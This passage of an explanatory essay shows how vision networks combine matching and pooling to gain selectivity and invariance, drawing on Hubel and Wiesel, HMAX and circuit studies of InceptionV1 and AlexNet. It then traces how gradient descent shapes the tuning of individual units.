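A network can compute an input such as "wavy coat" from pixels in stages, by repeating two simple operations. One gives a high output only when several features occur together, which adds selectivity. The other gives a high output when any one of several features occurs, which adds invariance.

### Matching and pooling

Matching, or conjunction, resembles the logical AND. Take a ReLU unit with two inputs a and b, each between 0 and 1, and a bias of −1:

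output = max(0, a + b − 1)

The output is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 when either input is 0. Inputs of 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.5, so the output varies with the strength of the match. With more inputs and unequal weights, the weights act as a template, and the output is high when the large inputs line up with the large weights.

Pooling resembles the logical OR. Its simplest form takes the largest input, max(a, b). If a and b represent the same feature at two places, the output stays the same when the feature moves between them, so the information about place is lost. Some networks have pooling layers that take a maximum, but ordinary units can also compute it, because for non-negative inputs max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a). With 3 and 7 this gives 3 + 4 = 7, and with 7 and 3 it gives 7 + 0 = 7.

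### From the cat's cortex to HMAX

The idea of alternating the two comes from physiology. In *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) described two types of cell. A simple cell responds to a bar or edge at one orientation and in one place. A complex cell also prefers one orientation, but tolerates shifts of the bar within a larger receptive field. They proposed that a complex cell gets this tolerance by combining input from several simple cells with the same orientation and neighbouring fields. *The Invariance Hypothesis Implies Domain-Specific Regions in Visual Cortex* calls simple cells AND-like and complex cells OR-like.

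Hubel and Wiesel inferred these connections from the receptive fields and the layout of the cortex, rather than tracing them. In a later paper on monkeys, they called the hierarchy "possibly over-simplified" (Hubel and Wiesel, 1968).

In 1979 Kunihiko Fukushima turned the scheme into a working program, the neocognitron, which was used to recognise handwritten characters and later helped inspire convolutional networks. Its S-cells extract local features, and its C-cells tolerate small shifts of those features. Layers of the two types alternate, so the features become more complex in one layer and more tolerant of position in the next, as *Sparsity-Regularized HMAX for Visual Recognition* explains.

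Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio made pooling by the maximum central to HMAX, the model they published in 1999. They preferred the maximum to a sum for two reasons. Five weak matches of 0.2 add up to the same total as one perfect match, so a sum can't distinguish a clear edge from scattered fragments. A sum also grows with the size of an object, because a larger object excites more inputs.

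The first layer of HMAX contains filters for edges at four orientations. The second takes the maximum over neighbouring positions and sizes, the third combines pairs of orientations, and the fourth takes the maximum again. Each unit at the top compares the resulting list of numbers with a stored list, using the same bell-shaped formula as the model neuron of Zoccolan and colleagues.

Riesenhuber and Poggio tuned 21 of these top units, each to a single view of a different object shaped like a bent paperclip. They then rotated, resized or moved the paperclip until one of 60 others excited the unit more. On average, a unit still responded most to its own paperclip across 31 degrees of rotation in depth, a fourfold range of sizes and 4.6 degrees of visual angle in position. The test therefore measures both how well a unit tolerates these changes and how well it tells similar objects apart.

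Such a model needs almost no extra learning to handle changes in position and size, because these shift or scale every feature in the same way whatever the object. Rotation in depth takes more learning, because two objects can look alike from the front but quite different from the side. The model has to learn several views separately and then pool over them.

### A worked example

Dogs' heads are a case where pooling over views helps. Imagine a hidden unit with four inputs: L from a detector for dog heads facing left, R from one for heads facing right, W from one for long wavy hair, and S from one for the short sleek coat of a Labrador. The first three have a weight of 1, the Labrador feature has a weight of −1, and the bias is −8:

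response = max(0, L + R + W − S − 8)

These are invented activations for four images.

| Image | L | R | W | S | Total | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever facing left | 8 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Retriever facing right | 1 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Labrador facing left | 9 | 1 | 3 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| Shaggy cream rug | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two retrievers get nearly the same response even though they excite different head detectors. The Labrador excites the left-facing detector more than either retriever does, but it gets no response.

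Each part of the formula is needed. Without R, the output for the retriever facing right drops to 0. Without S, the output for the Labrador rises to 5, only one less than for the retriever facing right. Without the bias, the output for the rug rises from 0 to 8.

Pooling by adding L and R fails when both detectors are active. Two Labradors facing each other might give L = 9, R = 9, W = 3 and S = 6, for a response of 7, which matches the highest response to a retriever. Replacing L + R with max(L, R) reduces the response to the two Labradors to 0 and gives responses of 6 and 5 to the retrievers.

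### Parts that do not belong together

If the Labrador is on the shaggy rug, the head detectors still give 9 and 1 and the sleek coat still gives 6, but the rug raises W to 8. The response is then 4, or 3 with the maximum, while the retriever facing right gets only 6, or 5 with the maximum. The unit receives one number for heads and one for wavy hair, and neither indicates whether the hair is on the dog.

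The main objection to the whole scheme is that it can mistake features of separate objects for features of one object. VanRullen, Reddy and Fei-Fei (2005) describe a system that has to detect red objects moving to the right. If it only checks that a "red" detector and a "rightward" detector are both active, it will mistakenly respond to a white object moving right beside a stationary red one.

Geman (2007), in *Invariance and selectivity in the ventral visual pathway*, attributes the problem to pooling too early. For example, two units with receptive fields one directly above the other may each detect a piece of vertical line and tolerate sideways shifts. Both are active whether the pieces form one long line or two fragments that do not meet. If each piece can be in any of ten positions, the pair responds to 100 arrangements, but the pieces line up in only ten of them.

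Geman writes that conjunctions of tolerant parts "make for sloppy detectors of compositions". How often this matters depends on what else is in the image, and Geman argues that it matters a great deal because backgrounds consist of much the same pieces as objects. Geman's example comes from helping to write a program that reads the identification marks on silicon wafers and went into more than six thousand machines. Programs tolerant enough to read every version of a character also found characters in the patterned circuitry around it, while stricter programs missed real characters.

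### Larger conjunctions and their cost

The remedy is to match combinations of features before pooling. For the vertical line, ten units could each detect a complete line at one position, and an eleventh could take their maximum. The eleventh unit would respond to the ten straight arrangements, wherever the line is, but not to the other 90. The retriever unit could likewise pool over a detector for "head facing left, joined to a wavy-haired neck" and a detector for its mirror image. Neither detector would respond to a Labrador's head above a rug.

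Combining features this way takes a separate unit for each combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Eguchi, Mender and colleagues (2015), in *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape*, consider four-sided shapes whose sides may each be concave, straight or convex. Twelve units are enough to represent the sides separately, but giving each whole shape its own unit takes 81. With eight sides, the numbers would be 24 and 6,561. Even representing only pairs takes many units. Since n objects form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, a layer of 4,096 units with one for each pair can cover at most 91 objects.

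One compromise that needs fewer units is to pool in small steps. Suppose each piece of line may shift by only one position before the pieces combine. Five conjunction units then cover the ten positions. Together they accept 20 arrangements, ten of them straight and ten crooked by one step, and a later unit can pool over all five. A deep network can do this over many layers.

Riesenhuber and Poggio instead used many overlapping, medium-sized conjunctions. Rearranging an object's parts will usually break some of them, even if each one alone is easy to satisfy. Their first model had ten features below the top units. When a second paperclip appeared beside the preferred one, the model recognised the preferred one in 40 per cent of cases. They then built 4⁴ = 256 features, each combining four neighbouring edges, with each edge at one of four orientations. When they connected each top unit to the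 40 features that its object excited most, recognition rose to 90 per cent. Blocks of nine edges would have required 4⁹ = 262,144 features.

Geman was not persuaded, and wrote that systems built on such conjunctions were still far less selective than animal vision. That judgment predates the convolutional networks of the 2010s and no longer describes what machines can do, but the reasoning behind it still holds. Units that explicitly signal "this part is attached to that one" don't solve the problem, because either far too many are needed or they too must tolerate changes, and then their responses no longer identify which parts they relate. Geman proposed instead that neurons mark parts that fit together by firing in synchrony. A standard image network cannot do this, since its activations carry no timing. It has to rely on conjunctions, and training has to find useful ones among a vast number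 of candidates.

### The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1

Hubel and Wiesel had to infer the connections between neurons, but researchers can read them directly in an artificial network. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this for InceptionV1, a 2014 convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They first worked out what each unit responds to, using photographs that excite it and images synthesised to excite it. Then they examined the weights between units, which form small grids showing where an earlier feature must lie to excite or inhibit the later unit.

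One group of units handles dogs' heads, and its wiring is close to the worked example:

1. Over three layers, two mirrored sets of units respond to heads facing left and heads facing right.
2. At each step the two sets inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast between them.
3. Units in the next layer receive excitation from both sets and respond to heads facing either way.

Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases". The mutual inhibition has part of the same effect as the maximum did for the two Labradors, because strong evidence for both directions in the same place partly cancels.

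The weights also limit false combinations. Units for a head with a neck are excited only by heads on the correct side. Where the network combines the two head directions, the areas of excitation extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts converge on the same point. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that gradient descent found this more selective solution, since a network could have reached the same tolerance by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

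The evidence for the wiring is good because the weights can be inspected, but its importance to the final response is less certain. Olah and colleagues mention that parts of heads also influence the later units through more direct routes that bypass the left and right sets. They had planned but not yet run the obvious test of editing the weights to see whether the responses change as predicted. The circuit also does not explain how the network tells a retriever from a Labrador. The units at its end respond to dogs' heads in general, and a Labrador may excite them as much as a retriever does, so the circuit explains only tolerance of pose within a broad category.

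A car detector in the same network matches parts by position, with weights that favour wheels at the bottom of its input window and car windows at the top. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several units that mainly respond to dogs. Another unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Units like these are called polysemantic, and they show that pooling can combine unrelated things as easily as two views of one thing. A later layer can still recover the dog feature as long as dogs and cars seldom appear together.

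### Curve detectors

In the most thorough study of this kind, *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues spent months on ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges. When they rotated images that excited one unit, its response fell off in a bell shape while the response of the unit for the next orientation rose. Together the ten units cover nearly every orientation, and other units that respond to two orientations help fill the gaps.

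In tests with drawn curves, the units' responses changed little over a wide range of radii and hardly at all with colour or brightness. They depended strongly on orientation, and curves turned more than 45 degrees from the preferred angle produced the most negative totals before the ReLU. Each unit's response therefore forms a ridge when plotted against radius and orientation.

One of the ten, called 3b:379, is active for 11 per cent of image patches. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 patches by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. Strong activations came reliably from curves, but weak activations are far more common and came from many things. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted each activation by its size, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the unit's total output. They attribute much of the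 rest to noisy images and to faint curves that the labeller missed. That is plausible, but the label "curve detector" is still better supported for the unit's strong responses than for its weak ones.

The tolerance is also uneven. Imperceptible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes shifted a unit's activation by several standard deviations, so a unit can be tolerant on average but highly sensitive at particular points.

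Matching accounts for much of this tuning. At each point along the curve, simpler curve units in the previous layer excite a curve unit if they match the curve's angle there and inhibit it if they have the opposite orientation. The simpler units respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, but the ten later units do not, so selectivity increases from one layer to the next. Tolerance of radius may come from an even earlier layer, where some units prefer several nested curves of increasing size.

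Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (*Curve Circuits*, 2021) tested their understanding of the algorithm by setting the weights of a small network by hand. They report that its artificial curve units approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is stronger evidence than a plausible reading of the weights, because a wrong algorithm would probably have produced units with different tuning.

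### Shape and position in AlexNet

Circuit studies examine a few units closely, whereas Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, tested all 22,096 distinct units of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They used the same 362 white shapes on black that physiologists had used to test V4 neurons in monkeys.

Many V4 neurons respond to a particular curvature at a particular place on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. The standard model of this tuning multiplies a bell curve for curvature by a bell curve for angular position, so it predicts a strong response only when both are near the neuron's preferred values. Pospisil and colleagues measured how well the model's predictions correlated with each unit's responses. They also scored how well a unit kept its pattern of responses across shapes when the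 shapes moved, from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (perfect correlation). This second score measures relative tolerance, the term used above for monkey neurons.

| | Fit to the curvature model | Score for position |
|---|---|---|
| Best AlexNet unit | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Best values found in V4 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The V4 values come from two separate sets of recordings, so no single neuron is known to have both.

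The same units had both properties, and both increased with depth. The fit to the curvature model improved only modestly from layer to layer, but the score for position rose steeply, and the typical unit matched or exceeded the typical V4 neuron only in the four deepest layers. In the second layer, by contrast, one unit's overall response was still 87 per cent of the maximum when the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, but its preferences among the shapes were almost unrelated to those at the centre.

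The network's design alone doesn't explain these results. Untrained AlexNet already has convolution and pooling, but with random weights only about 14 per cent of its units had a fit above 0.5, and units in the last layers rarely reached the position scores typical of the trained network. In a preliminary analysis, Pospisil and colleagues found that units whose weights were more uniform across positions tended to have higher position scores. Pooling would produce this pattern, but the correlation was weaker in higher layers.

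One unit in the fifth layer responded most to upward points, especially wolves' ears and steeples, and was suppressed by rounded forms. Pospisil and colleagues suggest that it may help to separate dog breeds with pointed ears from breeds without them. They did not test this, and it would not help to separate retrievers from Labradors, whose ears both hang down. The deep units also respond to more than outline. Among the ten final-layer units that best combined the two properties, the best photograph produced a response more than eight times as large as the best shape did.

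### How typical these units are

Researchers picked the dog-head and curve circuits because they were striking or easy to study. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in several other networks. But they called their evidence that the same features and circuits recur across networks "anecdotal", and it covered only simple features such as curves.

Neurons chosen at random are often harder to interpret. In a pilot test, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) drew 100 neurons at random from a vision network, synthesised images for each, and had an automated grader judge whether the images shared a clear concept. Only 28 per cent of the neurons passed, compared with 74 per cent of features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes a layer's activations as a longer list of features, few of them active at once. The low pass rate for neurons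 may mean that many of them pool over unrelated things, or that combinations of neurons represent the conjunctions, so it does not show that matching and pooling are absent.

Newer circuit studies have therefore looked beyond single units. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) examined layers that split into parallel branches with filters of different widths. In one such layer, units in the branch with filters five positions wide accounted for roughly 40 to 60 per cent of each animal-part feature, while colour features depended largely on the branch with single-position filters. This division makes sense if animal parts, unlike colours, depend on spatial arrangement, but it does not directly show how the network combines the parts.

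Other methods extract the wiring automatically. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) deletes the connections that matter least to a chosen feature, leaving a sparse circuit that still reproduces the feature's activations. The method recovered a shape detector built from simpler parts, and separate small circuits that feed into one polysemantic feature.

A circuit that reproduces a unit's activation may still have little effect on the network's output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the general point that selectivity is distinct from causal contribution. Editing weights or activations can test causal contribution. According to *EXP-CAM* (2025), Rajaram and colleagues extracted circuits for concepts from vision models in 2024 and changed the models' predictions by editing those circuits. A similar experiment on a retriever unit would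 remove the inhibition it receives from Labrador features and measure whether its response to Labradors rises while its response to retrievers stays the same.

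## How training shapes a neuron's tuning

Gradient descent starts from random weights and adjusts them using only photographs and their labels. Following how a single photograph changes the weights helps show how training produces a unit that responds to golden retrievers but not to Labradors. The calculation is simplest for readout units.

### What one photograph does to a readout unit

Let h be the list of activations in the last hidden layer, and w_k the weights of the readout unit for class k. The unit's score is z_k = w_k·h + b_k. The network turns all the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

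p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class c:

L = −ln p_c = −z_c + ln[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

If z_k rises slightly, the second term rises at the rate p_k. The first term falls at the rate 1 if k is the correct class, and otherwise doesn't change. Writing y_k for a label that is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the slope of the loss is p_k − y_k. A change in one weight alters the score in proportion to the activation it multiplies, so

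gradient of L with respect to w_k = (p_k − y_k)h

Gradient descent therefore adds η(y_k − p_k)h to the weights, where η is a small number called the learning rate.

A golden retriever photograph with a retriever probability of 0.6 pulls the golden retriever unit's weights with strength 0.4 towards the activations it produces. A Labrador photograph with a retriever probability of 0.3 pushes the weights away from its activations with strength 0.3. A lorry photograph with a retriever probability of 0.0001 pushes with a strength of only 0.0001, so it would take 3,000 of them to match the Labrador photograph.

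Suppose the last hidden layer has units for dogs' heads, wavy hair and sleek coats, with these invented activations:

| | Dog's head | Wavy hair | Sleek coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever photograph | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Labrador photograph | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Pull: 0.4 × retriever | +3.2 | +2.8 | +0.4 |
| Push: −0.3 × Labrador | −2.7 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| Total change (times η) | +0.5 | +1.9 | −1.4 |

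The pull and the push nearly cancel for the dog's head, which both photographs contain. They leave a positive weight on wavy hair and a negative one on sleek coats, the same signs as in the retriever unit wired by hand above. The pull alone would do little to separate the two photographs, because it raises the Labrador's score by 39.6η, almost as much as the retriever's 45.6η. After both corrections, the retriever's score is up by 15.9η and the Labrador's by only 1.8η.

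The same rule makes the unit respond across the class. An image of a retriever swimming at dusk, to which the network gives a probability of 0.05, pulls with strength 0.95, while an easy portrait at 0.99 pulls with strength 0.01. The retrievers that the network gets wrong, and the images of other classes that it mistakes for retrievers, therefore change the unit most. Invariance and selectivity both come from correcting these errors, and both stop improving once the errors are small. A retriever whose score leads every rival by a wide margin exerts almost no pull, whether that score is 6 or 16, so training does little to make the unit respond equally to all retrievers.

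### Why a hidden unit need not match a class

A hidden unit j affects the loss only through the readout units it feeds, so its correction adds up theirs. If w_kj is the weight from unit j to the readout unit for class k, the signal that reaches unit j is

δ_j = Σ_k (y_k − p_k) w_kj

When a ReLU unit j is active for a photograph, gradient descent adds ηδ_j x to its incoming weights. Here η is the learning rate, δ_j is the rate at which the loss falls as the unit's input rises, and x is the list of activations in the layer below. If the unit is inactive, the photograph doesn't change its weights. Backpropagation computes δ_j layer by layer, starting from the output. For each active hidden unit, it adds up the δ values of the units in the layer above, each multiplied by the weight connecting the two units.

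Suppose a network gives a photograph of a golden retriever probabilities of 0.6 for golden retriever, 0.3 for Labrador, 0.1 for tabby cat and 0 for lorry. The errors y_k − p_k are then +0.4, −0.3, −0.1 and 0. Here are three hidden units with different outgoing weights.

| Hidden unit | To retriever | To Labrador | To lorry | Signal δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports both dogs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.05 |
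| Supports one dog against the other | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.35 |
| Supports retriever and lorry | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.20 |

The unit that separates the two breeds gets the strongest signal. The unit that responds to both retrievers and lorries also gets a positive signal, and it would get another from a photograph of a lorry. These two signals would conflict only if the network confused retrievers with lorries, which it seldom does. As long as other units tell the two apart, reducing the loss does not require this unit to respond to only one of them. Polysemantic units like the one for cats and cars in InceptionV1 are therefore not a sign that training has failed.

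The freedom is even greater in a network without ReLUs, where it can be described exactly. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer in which every unit outputs its weighted sum. Multiplying the incoming weights by any invertible matrix Q and the outgoing weights by its inverse leaves every output unchanged, though each hidden unit now responds to a different mixture of inputs. Two such networks, trained from different small random weights, ended up with quite different tuning in their single units, but the pattern of similarities between items across the whole hidden layer was nearly identical.

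A ReLU removes most of this freedom because it acts on each unit separately, but Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) found in *Make Haste Slowly* that it need not favour tidy units. They gave a small ReLU network an object and one of several contexts, and trained it to list the object's properties, some of which held in every context and others in only one. A tidy solution would keep a separate group of hidden units for each context. The trained network behaved as if its context-dependent groups were each active in two contexts. Each group produced some wrong properties, which the other groups cancelled. Jarvis and colleagues argue that the network learns this shared arrangement because it lowers the loss fastest, since units that serve several contexts get useful corrections more often. Adding contexts or hidden layers strengthened the effect. The task is tiny and used squared error instead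 of cross-entropy, but the argument about frequent corrections would seem to apply also to a hidden unit that can help with twenty breeds.

A hidden unit can still come to match a class, sometimes without any label for that class. *Intraclass clustering* (2021) tracked single neurons while networks learned CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 superclasses. One neuron came to separate rockets from the rest of their superclass, although nothing in the training targeted that distinction. Rockets were the most extreme case of the 100 classes, and very few others came close to their score. The neuron for rays, the median case, separated rays from the rest of their superclass less clearly.

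### Broad distinctions before fine ones

The size of each correction also affects the order in which a network learns. Saxe and colleagues worked out that order exactly for their linear networks. The input x represents an item, such as a canary, and the target is a list of its properties, such as "can fly". The output is ŷ = W²W¹x, where W¹ and W² are the first and second layers of weights.

Their method is to split the correlations between items and properties into independent parts, using a standard piece of algebra called the singular value decomposition. Each part is a distinction, for instance animals against plants, together with the properties that go with it. Its singular value s measures how much of the data the distinction accounts for. If a(t) is the strength with which the network has learned a distinction by time t, then, for small initial weights,

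τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the time scale. Because each layer's correction is multiplied by the weights of the other layer, the growth depends on a itself. While a is tiny almost nothing happens, then it shoots up, and then it levels off at s. Starting from a small value ε, the time to come within ε of the final strength is

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

so strong distinctions come first. With a single layer of weights the equation is τ db/dt = s − b, the time is τ ln(s/ε), and the network learns nearly everything at once.

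In an invented example, the items to be learned are a golden retriever, a Labrador, a lorry and a van. The two dogs share eight properties, the two vehicles share eight others, and each item has one property of its own. Up to a common scale, the distinction between dogs and vehicles has s = √17, or about 4.1, and the distinction between the two dogs has s = 1. With ε = 0.001, the network with a hidden layer finishes learning the first distinction at 2.0τ and the second at 6.9τ. In between, it distinguishes dogs from vehicles but not one dog from the other. At that stage, its output for the golden retriever's own property has risen to about 0.5 for both dogs and is 0 for both vehicles. The output later rises to 1 for the golden retriever and falls back to 0 for the Labrador. Saxe and colleagues describe the same effect in their own example, where the network for a time partly predicts that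 salmon can fly. They compare it with children's mistaken beliefs, such as that worms have bones.

This result comes from a much simpler setting than image classification. The network is linear, its weights start small, and it is trained on squared error. The inputs are uncorrelated, so the retriever's input is no more like the Labrador's than like the lorry's. Each item has only one input, so the theory doesn't cover invariance to pose, lighting or anything else. The hierarchy comes from the targets, where related items share properties. In ImageNet, the label "golden retriever" has no more in common with "Labrador" than with "lorry", so if classifiers also learn broad distinctions first, the cause must be in the pictures. Even in the theory, broad distinctions don't always come first, since Saxe and colleagues construct similarity patterns in which narrower categories have the largest singular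 values.

### The order in real classifiers

Real classifiers seem to learn broad distinctions before fine ones. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) tracked training in ResNet-18, ResNet-50, MobileNet-V3 and the transformer ViT-B/16. In the early epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images), the networks mostly learned boundaries between large groups of classes, and they learned finer boundaries later. The hierarchy is strongest midway through training, because very long training tends to space all the class averages equally, a state called neural collapse.

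An older experiment hints at the mechanism. *Stiffness* (2019) measured whether a small training step on one image also lowers the loss on another. In a ResNet trained on the 100 fine classes of CIFAR-100, steps on one class tended to help other classes in the same superclass, though the network had never seen a superclass label. The effect also divided the classes roughly into living and non-living things. If the same holds for dogs, a photograph of a retriever early in training improves features that Labradors and poodles also need. Those shared features would get corrections from a hundred breeds, while a feature that separates two retrievers would get them only from those two.

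The fine distinction therefore depends a good deal on the labels. If both breeds were labelled "dog", there would be no retriever unit and no error to push it away from the Labrador photograph. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) argues more generally that, with coarse labels, a network can reach a low loss using the features that most members of a class share, without learning rarer ones. Labelling the subclasses makes those rarer features common within their own label. A neuron can still come to respond to a subclass that has no label, as the rocket neuron did, but this can't be relied on.

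#### An early burst of class selectivity

The timing of class selectivity seems to contradict this. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) computed the class selectivity index for the channels of ResNet-50 at every epoch of training on ImageNet. The index rose sharply during the first epoch in every part of the network. It fell over the next few epochs and then settled in the early and middle layers, but stayed high in the last block of layers.

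Units looked most selective for single classes at the point in training when, according to *Hypernym Bias*, networks were learning broad groups. The selectivity index may explain this, because it can be high even for a unit that several classes share. A unit that responds equally to 100 breeds of dog and to nothing else scores about 0.82. Units for broad groups could therefore make up most of the early peak. Counting how many classes excite each unit at each epoch would settle this, which the published averages don't.

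The early burst of class selectivity does seem to matter for learning. Ranadive and colleagues added a penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers. Networks penalised from the start ended up significantly less accurate, while those first penalised after one to five epochs did about as well as networks with no penalty. Rewarding selectivity did not help. A strong penalty in the first epoch may disturb training in other ways, and Ranadive and colleagues leave the mechanism open. They suggest that the network is almost linear at this stage, so later layers can pass on crude class signals from earlier ones. In support, they report that activations in early and late layers were much more alike in the first epochs than afterwards. If they are right, the linear theory is most realistic early in training, which is when it predicts that the broad distinctions are learned.

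Newer work has also tracked when tuning appears in a transformer, though for orientation, a much simpler property. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) showed striped patterns at 36 orientations to successive training checkpoints of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer trained to match images with captions. Units in the shallowest layers became selective for orientation very early in training. Early and middle layers ended with more orientation-selective units than an untrained network has, while deep layers gradually lost theirs. Mohan and colleagues interpret this loss as a shift toward representing meaning. That is plausible, but striped patterns can only show that the deep units stopped responding to orientation. Finding out what they respond to instead would require a test with objects.

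### What training removes

To ignore the lighting, a unit has to lose information. To test whether training causes this loss or the architecture does so by itself, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Prune and distill*, compared a trained VGG-16 with a copy that had random weights. They sampled 250 units from each layer, showed them 1,500 photographs, and measured the mutual information between each unit's activation and the part of the image in its receptive field. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from knowing another, and they expressed it as a share of the total uncertainty.

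| Property | In the trained network |
|---|---|
| Average brightness | Drops greatly in the very first layer, then keeps falling |
| Contrast | Rises to a peak in the third layer, then falls below the untrained network |
| Orientation of the main edge | Peaks in the fifth layer, then falls sharply |
| Corners (two main edges) | Peak in the fifth layer, then fall more gradually |
| Object category | Low for about half the depth, then rises, most abruptly in the final layers |

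Training makes a unit less sensitive to overall brightness. Adding the same amount of light to every pixel changes the unit's total by that amount times the sum of its weights. Random weights in a small filter often have mostly the same sign, so their sum is far from zero. Training produces filters whose positive and negative weights nearly balance, so the added light barely changes the total.

Contrast and orientation follow a different course, because the network first needs them to build more complex features. It detects edges from differences in brightness, and corners from edges. Once a layer has built the more complex feature, a unit's remaining sensitivity to the simpler one no longer helps to identify the object.

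To test whether later layers would lose low-level information even without training, Muratore and colleagues built hybrid networks that kept their trained weights up to a certain layer and had random weights after it. In the random layers, information about contrast grew, whereas the trained network would have removed it. Information about brightness also stayed higher than in the fully trained network. Much of the information about orientation disappeared even in random layers, probably because receptive fields grow, but only training reduced it to the final low level. Training therefore actively removes low-level information, and the architecture contributes to the loss.

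Along the rat's visual cortex, as in the network, neurons carry less information about brightness and contrast and more about objects. The trends match in overall direction, but they don't pair individual layers with cortical areas. In VGG-16, a linear classifier that used a random hundred units from one layer also became more accurate at about the depth where single units began to carry information about category. These results don't show how much of that information separates one breed from another, because a unit that distinguishes only animals from vehicles would also add to the total.

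Muratore and colleagues chose VGG-16 because its receptive fields are easy to define, unlike those of transformers or networks with shortcuts between layers. Mohan and colleagues saw a loss of orientation tuning in the deep layers of a transformer, which suggests that this part of the pattern is not unique to VGG-16.

### Does invariance carry over to other classes?

A network that learns to ignore blur by training on blurred retrievers may or may not also ignore blur in a picture of a lorry, and whether it does is evidence of what its units have learned. A unit for wavy hair that has become tolerant of blur should stay tolerant whatever the animal. If the network has merely memorised how blurred retrievers look, the training will help only with retrievers.

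In *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*, Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020) trained networks on some classes in both normal and altered form, and on the remaining classes only in normal form. They then tested the networks on altered images from both groups. With AlexNet, they used FaceScrub, a collection of face images, and twelve alterations, including blur, noise, colour changes, thinning and rotation. With ResNet-18, they used ImageNet and four of the twelve.

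When only a few classes had appeared altered in training, the network recognised altered images of those classes almost perfectly and did badly on altered images of the others. It had learned to use the alteration as a clue to the class. If retrievers are the only blurred things in the training set, blur is excellent evidence for a retriever, and the gradient strengthens any unit that detects it. The network's errors fit this account, since it mostly mistook altered images of the other classes for classes that had been altered in training. As the number of altered classes grew, the alteration became less useful for identifying the class, and accuracy on the remaining classes improved.

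To see whether single units had changed, Jang and colleagues computed for each unit and image

1 − |f(T(x)) − f(x)| / [f(T(x)) + f(x)]

where f(x) is the activation for the normal image and f(T(x)) for the altered one. A unit that gives 8 to a sharp picture and 4 to a blurred one scores 0.67. They averaged only over images that made the unit active, to leave out the trivial invariance of a silent unit. In the second-to-last layer, the scores rose with the number of classes that had appeared altered. They were nearly the same for classes the network had seen altered and classes it had not, except when there was hardly any invariance to speak of. Accuracy on the classes never seen altered went up with these scores. Accuracy on the others did not need them, so a network can recognise altered images without having invariant units. In those cases, some units had specialised in normal images and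 some in altered ones, with many in between.

Invariance to local changes such as blur grew about twice as much as invariance to geometric changes. For rotations of 90 or 180 degrees, accuracy on the unseen classes improved by only a few percentage points. Transfer came sooner among faces than among the more varied classes of ImageNet, perhaps because all faces have the same layout. If so, tolerance learned from Labradors should help with retrievers more than tolerance learned from lorries would, but the study did not test pairs of breeds.

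Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, studied rare classes and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They used Kuzushiji-49, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, and cut it down to 7,864 training examples, with 4,828 in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. They made three versions of the data, rotating each character by a random angle in one, varying the brightness of the background in another, and varying the thickness of the strokes in the third. Within each version, every class underwent the same kind of change, so a network could in principle learn it from the large classes and apply it to the small ones.

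Networks mostly don't transfer the tolerance for image changes they learn on common classes to rare ones. Zhou and colleagues altered test images in three ways and measured how far the network's probabilities moved. Across 30 training sets, each with a different ranking of the classes by size, the probabilities moved more for rarer classes under all three kinds of change. Showing the rare classes more often in the later epochs reduced the trend but didn't remove it, since repeating the same five images, for example, doesn't add new angles. The trend was the same in a control experiment where every class had the same number of original characters and the larger classes only had more altered copies of them. The tolerance therefore depends on the variety of changes a class has gone through in training.

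The two studies can be reconciled because they measured different things. Jang and colleagues scored hidden units, in classes that were not artificially rare. Zhou and colleagues scored the final probabilities, which also depend on the readout weights. A readout unit trained on only five examples of its class may give weight to accidental features they share, even if the hidden units below it are fairly tolerant. Tolerance to rotation transferred poorly in both studies. A network has a better chance of learning tolerance for the golden retriever, which has hundreds of ImageNet photographs and a hundred related breeds, than for a rare character. However, an unusual pose that few dogs adopt presents much the same problem as a rare class.

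Zhou and colleagues also tried to make the network more invariant on the rare classes. They trained an image generator, without class labels, to imitate the variation in the whole dataset, and used it to make altered copies of the rare characters. The network became more invariant on the rare classes to the two kinds of change the generator was trained on, background and stroke thickness.

### How irrelevant features get in

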